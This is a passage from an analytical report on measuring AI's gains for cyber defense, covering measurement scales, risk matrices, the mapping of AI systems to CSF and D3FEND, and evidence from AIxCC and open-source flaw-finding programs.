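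An *interval* scale, such as clock time, also has equal steps, so differences are meaningful, but its zero is arbitrary. If the company locks the clerk's account at nine in the morning instead of three, the intruder has had six more hours, but nine o'clock is not three times as late as three o'clock.

A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful as well as differences. Hours an intruder spends inside, records stolen, money lost and the chance of a successful attack are all measured on ratio scales. For example, an intruder who stays for nine hours has stayed three times as long as one who leaves after three.

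Most published ratings of AI's benefits are either ordinal scales or not scales at all. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, includes a scale of "defensive benefit" that starts at "negligible". It rates requests to a model to help decide which ones the model should refuse. The scale combines how wide a class of attacks a request would help against with whether it would find weaknesses or fix them, so two requests can have the same rank for different reasons. A footnote mentions that the scale could be split in two.

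Suppose an analyst ranks AI's help to attackers as "high" for spreading through a network, and its help to defenders as "medium" for detecting the spread and "medium" for containing it. To find out which side AI helps more, the analyst turns the ranks into numbers and adds them up for each side.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Attacker (one high) | Defender (two mediums) | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
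| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | Defender |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 | 4 | Attacker |

All three sets of numbers keep the ranks in order, so the ranks give no reason to prefer one set. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several sets of numbers in use for the same five ranks, including one that goes up by one at each step and one that doubles. The result in the table depends entirely on which set is used, because the attack and the defense are the same in every row.

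Averaging doesn't solve the problem. The defender's average is medium under every code, so the attacker always leads, but only because averaging ignores that the defender has two improvements. Even saying that the attacker's score is higher than either of the defender's assumes that "high" means the same size of improvement on both sides. An analyst who ranked attackers' gains and defenders' gains separately has no basis for that assumption.

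Ranks can put priorities in order, and the priorities NIST now prefers to drop could have done no more than that. Ranks can't be added or subtracted, so calculating a net balance requires figures on an interval or ratio scale, in the same unit for both sides.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticize using Stevens's types to guide the design of statistical software. Stevens conceded that averaging ranks often leads to "fruitful results", with errors that depend on how unequal the steps between ranks are. But the example in the table doesn't rely on his typology. An analyst who wants to add ranks has to defend one particular set of numbers, and with the evidence to do that, they could use it instead of the ranks.

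### What risk matrices can and cannot do

Security teams have long used ranks in the risk matrix, a grid that combines a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it is. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than random guessing.

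Krisper repeats an example of such a reversal that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the small spill has negligible severity, so the standard's matrix rates it as a medium risk and the larger spill as a high one. Over a week, the small spills total 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

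A map of defensive gains could go wrong in the same way if it combined a rank for how much an AI system helps with a rank for how many defenders use it. The most powerful systems may be available to the fewest defenders, as with Mythos Preview in spring 2026, so the two ranks could easily be negatively correlated, which is the situation Cox warns about.

A reasonable reply to these criticisms is that people use matrices where they have little else. Talbot (2017), a risk practitioner, argues in *What's right with risk matrices?* that hard data are usually lacking and that matrices help a group agree on what to look at first. A top-ten risk needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth. Talbot thinks most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix by itself, and insists on precise definitions of each risk and rating.

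*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed rarer. The matrix put the real infections in a sensible order, although its "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers produced the reversal Cox predicted only by adding invented cases based on the pattern in the data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

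Both sides could be right about AI and cyber defense, because ranking tools and calculating a net balance are different tasks. Ranks are enough for a security manager deciding which three AI tools to try first, and waiting for a randomized trial of each would be silly. Talbot's defense doesn't extend to calculating a net balance, since he too says that the numbers in a matrix have no mathematical meaning beyond relative ranking.

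### A record for each score

Each entry in a map could have a short record with six fields instead of a single rank. The table shows one record for an invented alert-sorting system at the clerk's company and another for Anthropic's open-source scan as of May 2026.

| Field | Alert sorting at the clerk's company (invented) | AI flaw-finding in open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Median hours from first alert to locked account | Serious flaws patched |
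| Baseline | Same company, year and budget, with its old alert tool: 7 hours | Same projects without the model's reports: no figure |
| Effect, with range | 4 hours shorter (80 percent range: 1 to 6) | 75 patches so far; net effect unknown |
| Grade of evidence | B | C |
| Share of defenders using it | 15 percent of similar companies | More than 1,000 projects scanned; share unknown |
| Harm from errors | Two employees wrongly locked out each month | Extra work for overloaded maintainers |

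The grades run from A to D. An A is for a randomized trial with defenders doing their real work, and a B is for a comparison in real use without random assignment. A C is for a laboratory test, or a count from real use with nothing to compare it to. Expert judgement gets a D. The grades are ordinal, so an analyst shouldn't multiply an effect by its grade to get a "confidence-adjusted" gain. It also helps to note who measured the gain, because security vendors often supply the figures for their own products.

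The share of defenders needs a clear denominator. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organizations beyond the original 50 or so. These roughly 200 organizations are a tiny share of all those with computers to protect, but their software runs on a large share of those computers. A record could reasonably count either the organizations using the model or the people relying on software the model has helped fix, as long as it states which.

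Harm from errors gets its own field only when it affects something other than the stated outcome. The four-hour figure already includes the delay when the alert-sorting system overlooks an intruder, but it doesn't include the harm to employees the system locks out by mistake. Large volumes of output can also do harm. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs of bug reports have forced some reporting programs to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Even accurate reports take time to check, so a maintainer who spends the week on minor ones may not get to a serious one.

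### Estimates from experts

For many entries nobody has run a trial, and if the effect is left blank, somebody usually treats it as zero later. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) openly start from zero in their model of the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. With no gain for defenders, their illustrative figure for the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year. It falls to $43.1 billion if they assume that defensive AI cancels out half of the extra harm from the more basic attacks, such as phishing and common malware. They describe their view that defensive AI is most mature against these attacks as a judgement, not a measurement, and call a proper model of defensive gains "necessary work".

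Structured interviews with experts can replace such assumptions with estimates that other people can inspect. In the Delphi method, experts answer in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) to estimate attacker uplift. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group. In the standard form of IDEA, they then revise their answers privately, and the organizer combines the results.

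The same procedure would work for defensive gains. The question should have a definite answer, even if nobody will ever observe it. "How much does AI help with containment?" is too vague, so a better question would be, "Out of 100 companies with 200 to 500 employees and no night shift, each facing an intruder with a working password, how many lose customer records before locking the account?" Each expert would answer twice, once for companies with their current tools and once for the same companies with a named AI system added.

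In IDEA, experts give each answer as a lowest plausible value, then a highest plausible value, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Starting with the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it.

The organizer should calculate the difference between each expert's two estimates before combining answers across experts. Suppose one expert thinks that 80 of the companies would lose records without the system and 65 with it, while another says 40 and 25. They disagree widely about the danger, but both expect the system to prevent losses at 15 companies. Combining the "with" and "without" answers separately would give two wide, overlapping ranges and hide that agreement. The experts should also discuss why their estimates without the system differ, since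 one of them may be imagining companies with better passwords.

Calibration means checking whether experts' ranges are as reliable as they claim. The organizer asks them questions with known answers that they are unlikely to have memorized, such as how long, on average, organizations in Verizon's 2026 breach report took to fully fix critical flaws. The answer is 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security. If an expert gives 80 percent ranges for ten such questions, about eight should contain the right answer. A well-calibrated expert would get five or fewer only about 3 percent of the time, so a score that low is a good reason to widen that expert's ranges or give them less weight. These questions test knowledge of the recent past, whereas the experts must judge what would have happened without an AI system. Asking them to predict the results of trials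 that are about to finish would be a closer test.

Panels take a lot of experts' time, and some researchers have tried using AI models as the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a simulated panel alongside a human one, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on evaluating such panels. One earlier study it reviews found that models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's and had a positive bias. That bias would be a problem in a panel estimating how much AI helps defenders. Simulated experts should therefore have to pass the same calibration test as human ones, with questions whose answers became known only after the model's training ended.

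## Assigning an AI system to CSF outcomes and D3FEND countermeasures

Each record in a map of defensive gains needs a CSF outcome (such as containing incidents), a D3FEND technique (such as locking an account), or, often, both. Vendors' descriptions are a poor guide to either, so the analyst has to assign them based on what the system does.

### How D3FEND links a countermeasure to an attack

D3FEND is a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the relationships between them. Its designers recorded what each attack technique and countermeasure does to digital artifacts, using relationships such as "produces", "analyzes", "accesses" and "installs", instead of matching techniques to countermeasures pair by pair. If a technique and a countermeasure act on the same artifact, software can infer that the two are related. Kaloroumakis and Smith considered this the main benefit of the design,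 because nobody has to enter the new links.

The artifacts form a hierarchy. For example, the configuration file of a Linux background service is a kind of service configuration file, which is a kind of system configuration file, and so on up to "file". An analyst can therefore look up the countermeasures that involve any kind of file, or only those that involve this one.

Suppose the intruder on the accounts clerk's machine finds a password hash that the network accepts in place of the password itself. D3FEND gets from this attack to a possible defense in four steps:

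1. The attack technique is Use Alternate Authentication Material (T1550). MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* describes attackers moving through a network with password hashes, application access tokens or Kerberos tickets (temporary passes that a network issues after a login).
2. Hashes, tokens and tickets all serve as credentials, so the artifact is a credential.
3. One countermeasure that acts on credentials is Credential Revocation (D3-CR). MITRE's *Credential Revocation* defines it as permanently deleting a set of credentials so that nobody can log in with them. The Aerospace Corporation's *Credential Revoking*, which reproduces an older version of the entry, gives "Credential" as the artifact.
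4. Since both act on credentials, D3FEND infers a link. MITRE's *Credential Eviction*, the entry for the wider group that includes D3-CR, lists T1550 among the related attack techniques.

The link means that revoking credentials may be relevant to this attack. It doesn't show how often revocation stops an intruder, or whether companies revoke credentials in time. MITRE labels the mappings "inferred, experimental", and Das (2021), in *Deep Dive into the NSA Funded MITRE D3FEND Framework*, notes that D3FEND isn't intended to "characterize the efficacy" of countermeasures. The relationship names can also be tentative. *ISADM* (2025), which combines D3FEND with two ways of describing threats, found the label "may-detect" on links between malware analysis and phishing attachments.

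Some of D3FEND's links between attack techniques and countermeasures are weak. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) gives the example of Dynamic Resolution, in which attackers keep changing the internet addresses that malware uses to reach its controller. D3FEND links it to DNS Denylisting, which blocks lookups of domains known to be malicious. That can cut the connection, but a domain registered an hour ago probably won't be on the list.

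Other links need even more care. MITRE's list for Credential Eviction also includes Account Access Removal, in which an attacker locks legitimate users out of their accounts. Locking the account the attacker is using might help, but locking the victims' accounts would keep those users out, as the attacker intended.

The number of links also depends on how MITRE describes the artifacts. According to MITRE's *D3FEND Resources*, the D3FEND team made the artifacts for Brute Force (guessing passwords by trial and error) more precise in June 2022. This produced new matches with Strong Password Policy, although strong passwords had not become any better at resisting guesses. The number of attack techniques linked to an AI system's countermeasures is therefore a poor measure of its benefit. The links also don't show whether a company has installed any of the countermeasures. This limits what can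 be concluded from *ISADM*, which reports tens of countermeasures for a single phishing technique and describes pairing attacks with countermeasures as a way of closing gaps in defense.

The latest ontology release in MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* is version 1.6.0, dated 31 August 2026. The previous release updated D3FEND to version 19 of ATT&CK, so neither includes the AI-enabled techniques that ATT&CK added in October. ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework*, vendor documentation from January 2026, reports more than 200 countermeasures. MITRE's pages list 27 for Model, 55 for Harden and 90 for Detect, a total of 172 across three of the seven tactics. These figures include both general techniques and the specific ones below them, so "Credential Hardening" and "Password Rotation" each count as one.

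### Classifying three AI systems

An AI system's input, its output and the work it leaves to the user are usually enough to find the right CSF outcomes and D3FEND countermeasures. Kaloroumakis and Smith began analyzing security technologies with a longer list of questions, which also included how someone could get around each technology. Answering every question took too long, and the documents often didn't contain the answers. They found that the type of input was a key to understanding how a technology works.

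The table applies this to three generic systems. The first finds and patches flaws in code, the second sorts alerts and the third contains intrusions.

| System | What it does | CSF outcome | D3FEND technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw patching | Finds a flaw in source code | Identifying, validating and recording vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01) | Asset Vulnerability Enumeration (D3-AVE), a loose fit |
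| Flaw patching | Rewrites the faulty code | Secure software development (PR.PS-06) | Source Code Hardening (D3-SCH) |
| Flaw patching | Installs the corrected version | Maintaining software (PR.PS-02) | Software Update (D3-SU) |
| Alert sorting | Assesses and ranks alerts from other tools | Analyzing potentially adverse events (DE.AE-02) | None |
| Containment | Locks an account | Containing incidents (RS.MI-01) | Account Locking (D3-AL) |
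| Containment | Clears stored logins | Containing incidents (RS.MI-01) | Authentication Cache Invalidation (D3-ANCI) |
| Containment | Cuts a machine off from the network | Containing incidents (RS.MI-01) | Network Isolation (D3-NI) |

**Flaw patching.** The input is source code, and the first output is a report of a flaw. ID.RA-01 includes validating vulnerabilities, so a system whose reports people must still check achieves only part of the outcome. D3FEND has no exact match for discovering an unknown flaw. Asset Vulnerability Enumeration adds vulnerability information to an organization's asset inventory, so it better describes a scanner that compares installed programs with a list of known flaws. If the AI also works out how several flaws combine, given a system's configuration and dependencies, System Vulnerability Assessment (D3-SYSVA) fits too.

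For the repair, the analyst should choose the most specific entry available. Source Code Hardening has several more specific entries below it, such as Integer Range Validation, which ensures that a number stays within valid limits. A system that only proposes patches shouldn't get PR.PS-02 or Software Update, because somebody still has to install the new version, and that person may work for a different organization. If the clerk's company runs a vendor's accounting software, the vendor can find and repair a flaw, but the company remains exposed until it installs the update. The analyst should put the repair in a record for the vendor and the update in a separate record for the company.

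An alert-sorting system takes in alerts and produces a ranked list with explanations, which is the analysis described in DE.AE-02. If it combines information from several sources, it also contributes to DE.AE-03. The CSF uses the word "triage" in a different outcome, RS.MA-02, which covers triaging and validating incident reports and belongs to Respond. Most alerts never become incidents, so a system that sorts raw alerts belongs under Detect, even if a company sells it under the same name as a system that sorts incident reports.

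None of D3FEND's 90 Detect techniques covers alert sorting. This seems to be because Kaloroumakis and Smith focus on functions that directly counter an attacker and leave aside the administrative functions that support them. The alerts themselves do come from D3FEND techniques. User Geolocation Logon Pattern Analysis (D3-UGLPA) might flag a login to the clerk's account from an unusual place, and Resource Access Pattern Analysis (D3-RAPA) might flag that the account is opening unfamiliar folders. Both techniques would produce their alerts without the AI, so they don't belong in the AI's record.

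That changes if the AI itself examines login records to see who has logged in to the clerk's machine and works out which other passwords the intruder might have taken. D3FEND calls this Credential Compromise Scope Analysis (D3-CCSA), and the AI system can be assigned to that entry.

**Containment.** All three actions in the table have the same CSF outcome but differ in what they stop and what they disrupt. Account Locking is temporary, so a mistake may keep the clerk from working for an hour. Credential Revocation is permanent, so after a mistake the company has to issue new credentials. Authentication Cache Invalidation removes stored logins so that an intruder can't keep using them. The record should list the actions the AI system is allowed to take and, where there are data, how often it takes each one. Eradicating an incident is a separate outcome (RS.MI-02), which locking an account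 may not achieve.

### Counting a gain twice

Kaloroumakis and Smith found that many security technologies contained more than one D3FEND technique, and Singer's *D3FEND Knowledge Graph Guides Security Architects to Design Better Cyber Defenses* describes the same pattern as one of MITRE's early insights. Listing an AI system in several places is therefore correct, but each entry should get only part of the system's benefit.

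The invented alert-sorting system at the clerk's company cut the median time from first alert to locked account from seven hours to three. One analyst records the four hours saved under DE.AE-02, because the system speeds up analysis. A colleague records them under RS.MI-01, because the account gets locked sooner. When they add up the map, they count the same four hours twice and get a total saving of eight hours, which is more than the seven hours the process originally took.

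The simplest fix is to choose one primary entry for each measured effect and mark the others as "contributes", without a number. If the company later adds a containment system and wants to credit each system separately, it needs three timestamps: when the alert appeared, when somebody judged it to be real, and when the account was locked. The change in the time between alert and judgement then belongs to DE.AE-02, and the change in the time between judgement and lock belongs to RS.MI-01. The company should use mean times, because the medians of the two intervals don't generally add up to the median of the whole.

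Separate systems can overlap too. Suppose that, out of 100 intrusions that would otherwise succeed, automated patching and automated containment would each stop 40. If 25 of the intrusions they stop are the same, the two systems together stop 55, but a map that adds their entries shows 80. Timestamps don't help here, so the analyst has to estimate the systems' combined effect, or at least their overlap.

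### Old countermeasures that run faster

An AI system that locks the clerk's account within a minute and an administrator who locks it by hand later are both using the D3FEND countermeasure Account Locking. If the company could already lock accounts, the AI system adds no new technique to its defenses, though it may reduce the time an intruder has. An analyst who looks only for new techniques will miss this gain, but counting every AI-assisted technique as new coverage will understate the company's earlier defenses.

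D3FEND deliberately ignores many differences in how products work. Kaloroumakis and Smith give the example of Process Code Segment Verification, which checks that a running program's machine code is what it should be. Several vendors had built tools for this over two decades, ranging from software on users' machines to compilers, which turn source code into programs. D3FEND groups all of these very different approaches under one technique because they solved the same problem.

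By the same reasoning, a neural network that classifies files as malicious or benign is doing File Analysis (D3-FA), as older tools were. Das, who worked for a security vendor, complained in 2021 that D3FEND had no entry for using deep learning to detect malicious files. In October 2023, MITRE added a separate taxonomy of analytic techniques, which makes it possible to describe the analysis without inventing a new countermeasure. A map can likewise put the AI method in one column and the countermeasure in another.

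Some cases are borderline. If nobody at the clerk's company works at night, it has no account locking between midnight and eight, and an AI system that locks accounts on its own during those hours provides something the company didn't have. The technique is still Account Locking, but the hours of coverage are new, and the analyst can note them in the record's description of the baseline.

### Gains that D3FEND leaves out

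D3FEND covers only countermeasures that involve digital artifacts. According to Kaloroumakis and Smith, a strong password policy is in scope because it changes how an organization configures its technology. A program that trains employees to recognize suspicious emails is out of scope, even though it might keep an employee from giving away a password. The CSF covers such training in PR.AT-01. If AI makes the training more effective, the record should have a CSF entry and "out of scope" in the D3FEND column. A blank or a zero there would suggest that someone had looked for a benefit and found none.

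Much of Govern has the same problem. An AI system might read hundreds of supplier contracts and help a company rank its suppliers by criticality (GV.SC-04), but ranking them doesn't counter an attack. But D3FEND's Operational Dependency Mapping (D3-ODM), which models how an organization's activities depend on people, systems and services, is close to the Govern outcome of understanding the services an organization depends on (GV.OC-05).

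Saved staff time is harder to place because it isn't a security outcome in either framework. If AI saves the company's analysts ten hours a week and they use those hours to check old accounts, the gain belongs with whatever improves as a result. If the company reduces the analysts' hours instead, it gets the same security at a lower cost. That saving should go in the budget comparison, and also recording it as better detection would count it twice.

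### Where the two frameworks disagree

Most D3FEND tactics have an obvious counterpart among the CSF functions, but a technique can belong to different functions depending on when and why a defender uses it.

| D3FEND tactic | Usual CSF function | A case that belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Identify | Mapping the services an organization depends on (Govern) |
| Harden | Protect | Changing passwords to shut out an intruder (Respond) |
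| Detect | Detect | Analyzing malware after declaring an incident (Respond) |
| Isolate | Protect | Cutting off an infected machine (Respond) |
| Deceive | None | Depends on what the bait is for |
| Evict | Respond | Removing a former employee's login (Protect) |
| Restore | Recover | Reissuing a credential after a false alarm (Protect) |

The D3FEND label depends on the action and the artifact, but the CSF label also depends on whether an incident was under way. Automatically converting D3FEND tactics to CSF functions would therefore get many records wrong.

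*Deceive* is the hardest tactic to map, because the CSF has no function for deception and none of its 106 subcategories mentions it. Suppose AI helps the clerk's company create a decoy account that appears to belong to a finance director. No employee has a reason to use the account, so a login is a strong sign of an intruder. The decoy's main benefit is therefore detection, and the best match is DE.CM-03, monitoring personnel activity and technology usage. NIST's implementation examples for that outcome include monitoring deception technology.

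A decoy file server could also give the company more time to respond. If the intruder spends two hours copying worthless records from it, the company has two more hours to lock the clerk's account, which contributes to RS.MI-01. SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, also describes decoys as a way to detect, deflect and analyze attacks. The analyst should file the AI system under the outcome the study measured, so the entry goes under Detect if the study counted intruders noticed and under Respond if it measured hours of delay.

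### Official crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another. MITRE's *Mappings* offers three for D3FEND, which link its techniques to ATT&CK's mitigations, to SP 800-53, and to a US defense agency's list that breaks security controls into smaller, checkable statements. None links D3FEND directly to the CSF, but NIST publishes crosswalks between SP 800-53 and the CSF, so an analyst can go from a D3FEND technique to an SP 800-53 control and then to CSF outcomes.

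This route is useful for finding candidates but too broad for a final classification. If a technique links to three controls and each control links to four outcomes, the analyst could get as many as twelve outcomes for one technique. Some will have little to do with the AI system, because a single control can cover several kinds of work. For instance, the account management control (AC-2) includes creating accounts, monitoring their use and disabling them, which can fall under the CSF functions Protect, Detect and Respond, respectively. A system that locks stolen accounts does only the last of these, but a search through AC-2 could return outcomes for all three.

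Large crosswalks have the same limitation. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* contains more than 6,300 links between controls and attack techniques. It saves organizations a great deal of work finding relevant controls, but the analyst still has to check which part of a control each AI system affects.

Crosswalks can also be out of date. MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* lists no D3FEND technique for guidance to software developers, only a comment that a future release will cover source code hardening. MITRE added Source Code Hardening in December 2024. The row for vulnerability scanning is also empty, with a similar comment, although D3FEND now has Asset Vulnerability Enumeration. An analyst who relied on this table would find no D3FEND technique for the flaw-patching system's work on source code.

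The entries for user training and threat intelligence programs are blank for a different reason. In its comments, MITRE places both outside D3FEND's scope, and in its comments on backups it also excludes comprehensive disaster recovery plans. When a crosswalk returns nothing, the analyst should therefore read the comment and search the current catalog before writing "none".

### Adding asset classes

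The Cyber Defense Matrix, created by the security practitioner Sounil Yu, shows which parts of a company an AI system protects, which is hard to see at a glance from the CSF functions or D3FEND's tactics. It's a grid with the five functions from Identify to Recover along one side and five classes of asset along the other: devices, applications, networks, data and users. Yu also says that technology matters most in Identify and Protect, reliance on people grows from Detect to Recover, and reliance on process is about the same throughout.

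The flaw-patching system belongs in the cells for applications under Identify and Protect. Locking the clerk's account belongs under Respond for users, and cutting off the clerk's machine belongs under Respond for devices. Where the alert-sorting system belongs depends on which alerts it receives. If the company connects it to laptops and email but not to the file server, a map with functions alone would still show a gain in Detect. The matrix would leave the cell for data under Detect empty, because the system receives no alert when the intruder copies the customer records.

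Adding the five asset classes turns five functions into 25 cells, and would turn the 106 CSF subcategories into 530. Most of those 530 cells would contain no evidence, and the extra cells would create more opportunities for double counting. For example, if the alert-sorting system covers all five classes, copying its four-hour saving into each cell would count it as twenty hours.

The full grid makes most sense for one organization choosing its own tools. Yu's suggested uses include finding gaps in a portfolio and allocating resources, and a company can check which of its assets a product covers. A map of evidence from many organizations could instead have an "assets covered" field in each record. Splitting a record by asset class is worthwhile if someone has measured the classes separately, or if the system works on only some of them. For example, a containment system that can isolate office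 laptops but has no access to cloud accounts should have a record for devices and a "not covered" entry for users.

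## Evidence for gains in Identify and Protect

Finding software flaws belongs under Identify (ID.RA-01), while writing, releasing and installing fixes belong under Protect (PR.PS-06 and PR.PS-02). AI clearly helps people find flaws, and it can write many of the fixes. There is much less evidence that it gets fixes installed sooner. The two functions also include inventories, settings and access rights, which research on flaws doesn't cover.

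### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that had to find and patch software flaws without human help, and seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the final using the teams' code and the organizers' database. The systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on open-source projects such as curl. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

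The scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, based on old flaws, so that the models couldn't reproduce the answers from their training data. To show that it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw, such as a file that crashed the program. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

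ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA reports that they found 86 percent and patched 68 percent of the ones they found. But 43 is 80 percent of 54 and 68 percent of 63, the total implied by the 86 percent figure, so the patching figure appears to be a share of all the planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known flaws, which lowers the shares to 77 and 61 percent. A map that includes these results should give the counts and the denominator.

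Older tools would have found many of the 54 flaws, so not all of them count as a gain from AI. Fuzzing, the standard automated method, feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same challenges, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, and six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of these. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage largely to language models, which could work out the format a file needed or get past a check that random changes almost never satisfy.

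The gain over fuzzing is therefore closer to 22 flaws than to 54. Fifteen of those 22 were in challenges where the system was told which recent code changes to examine, so the result may be better evidence of gains in reviewing new code than in searching the much larger amount of old code already in use.

#### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two AI patching tools an input that triggered each flaw. The coding agent Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic test for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts who read those patches judged 20 of them to be wrong. A simpler agent passed the tests on 57 flaws, and 26 of its patches were wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause, for example by capping how many times a loop could run. One patch made an image library produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and another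 introduced a memory leak.

The contest systems mostly did better, partly because several of them tested each patch against more inputs, but between 16 and 21 percent of the patches from the two highest-scoring systems were still wrong. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. However, Claude Code would have scored 84 percent if every patch that passed the tests had counted as correct, while its actual share of correct patches was 52 percent.

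#### The cost of a task and the cost of a fix

DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could be a patch, an input that triggers a flaw, an assessment of somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these, so one flaw could involve several tasks. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of using one good system, because seven teams were repeating each other's work, but it is a better starting point than $152 for a company estimating the cost of repairing a flaw.

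DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, which can run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty normally pays for one new flaw, not for each submission about it. The comparison also leaves out the time people spend checking results. When Zhang and colleagues tested the simpler patching agent, they spent $222 on the language model and a person-week checking the patches.

Reliability also affected the results. The winning system, from Team Atlanta, scored almost 80 percent more than the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to system breakdowns. Two strong systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The scores therefore understate what some of the methods could do, but a company would face similar breakdowns.

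The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. The official count was 18 found and 11 patched, while the later analysis lists 25 found and 12 patched. One finalist team then used its system on other open-source software. FuzzingBrain reports 62 new flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of these flaws and had released patches for 36.

### How many findings become fixes

AI developers had begun searching real software for flaws before the final. SC Media mentions that Google's Big Sleep agent appeared in 2024 and that Microsoft found 20 flaws in open-source bootloaders (the programs that start an operating system) with help from its Security Copilot. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, models'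 scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview and fixed them all in a single release, which is further than most findings get (ASD, 2026). ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, notes that the model found familiar kinds of flaw, but faster and in greater numbers. Because Mozilla was fixing its own code, the figures for Anthropic's scan of other people's open-source projects are a better test of the steps after discovery.

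By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes for the same program. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two accounts and found that their numbers were correct but measured different things.

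The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also include flaws for which a patch appeared without any reply from the maintainer. VulnCheck's tracking suggests that 217 is too low, because it found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalog of known flaws. The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives only 0.6 percent, but the 37,966 include flaws that nobody had reported to maintainers.

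Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after Anthropic sent the report, so the count can include flaws that a maintainer would have fixed anyway. In June, VulnCheck noted several ledger entries that were patched before Anthropic reported them, and one flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. As more people search the same code with similar tools, each program's count will overstate its contribution.

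Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of findings are real, but Cornelißen points out that this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have checked, about 17 percent of the total. The checked findings aren't a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the more serious ones. Duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix also count as real.

| Program | Found | Confirmed | Patched | Installed by users |
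|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC final, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 | Not applicable |
| FuzzingBrain after the contest | 62 | 43 | 36 | No figure |
| Mozilla, one Firefox version | 271 | 271 | 271 | No figure |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, November 2026 | 37,966 | 94.2% of 6,376 checked | 629 of 5,087 reported | No figure |

### Why a faster fix may shorten exposure only a little

The last column of the table matters because a flaw stays open on a computer until somebody installs the fix. Suppose the company that makes the accounts clerk's software learns of a flaw and takes 20 days to write a fix. The clerk's company installs it 40 days later, so it is exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the time to write the fix from 20 days to 2, a 90 percent reduction, the clerk's company is still exposed for 42 days, a reduction of 30 percent.

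| Case | Days to write the fix | Days to install it | Total exposure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 40 | 60 | |
| AI writes the fix | 2 | 40 | 42 | 30% |
| AI writes the fix instantly | 0 | 40 | 40 | 33% |
| Installation takes half as long | 20 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| AI writes the fix, and installation takes half as long | 2 | 20 | 22 | 63% |

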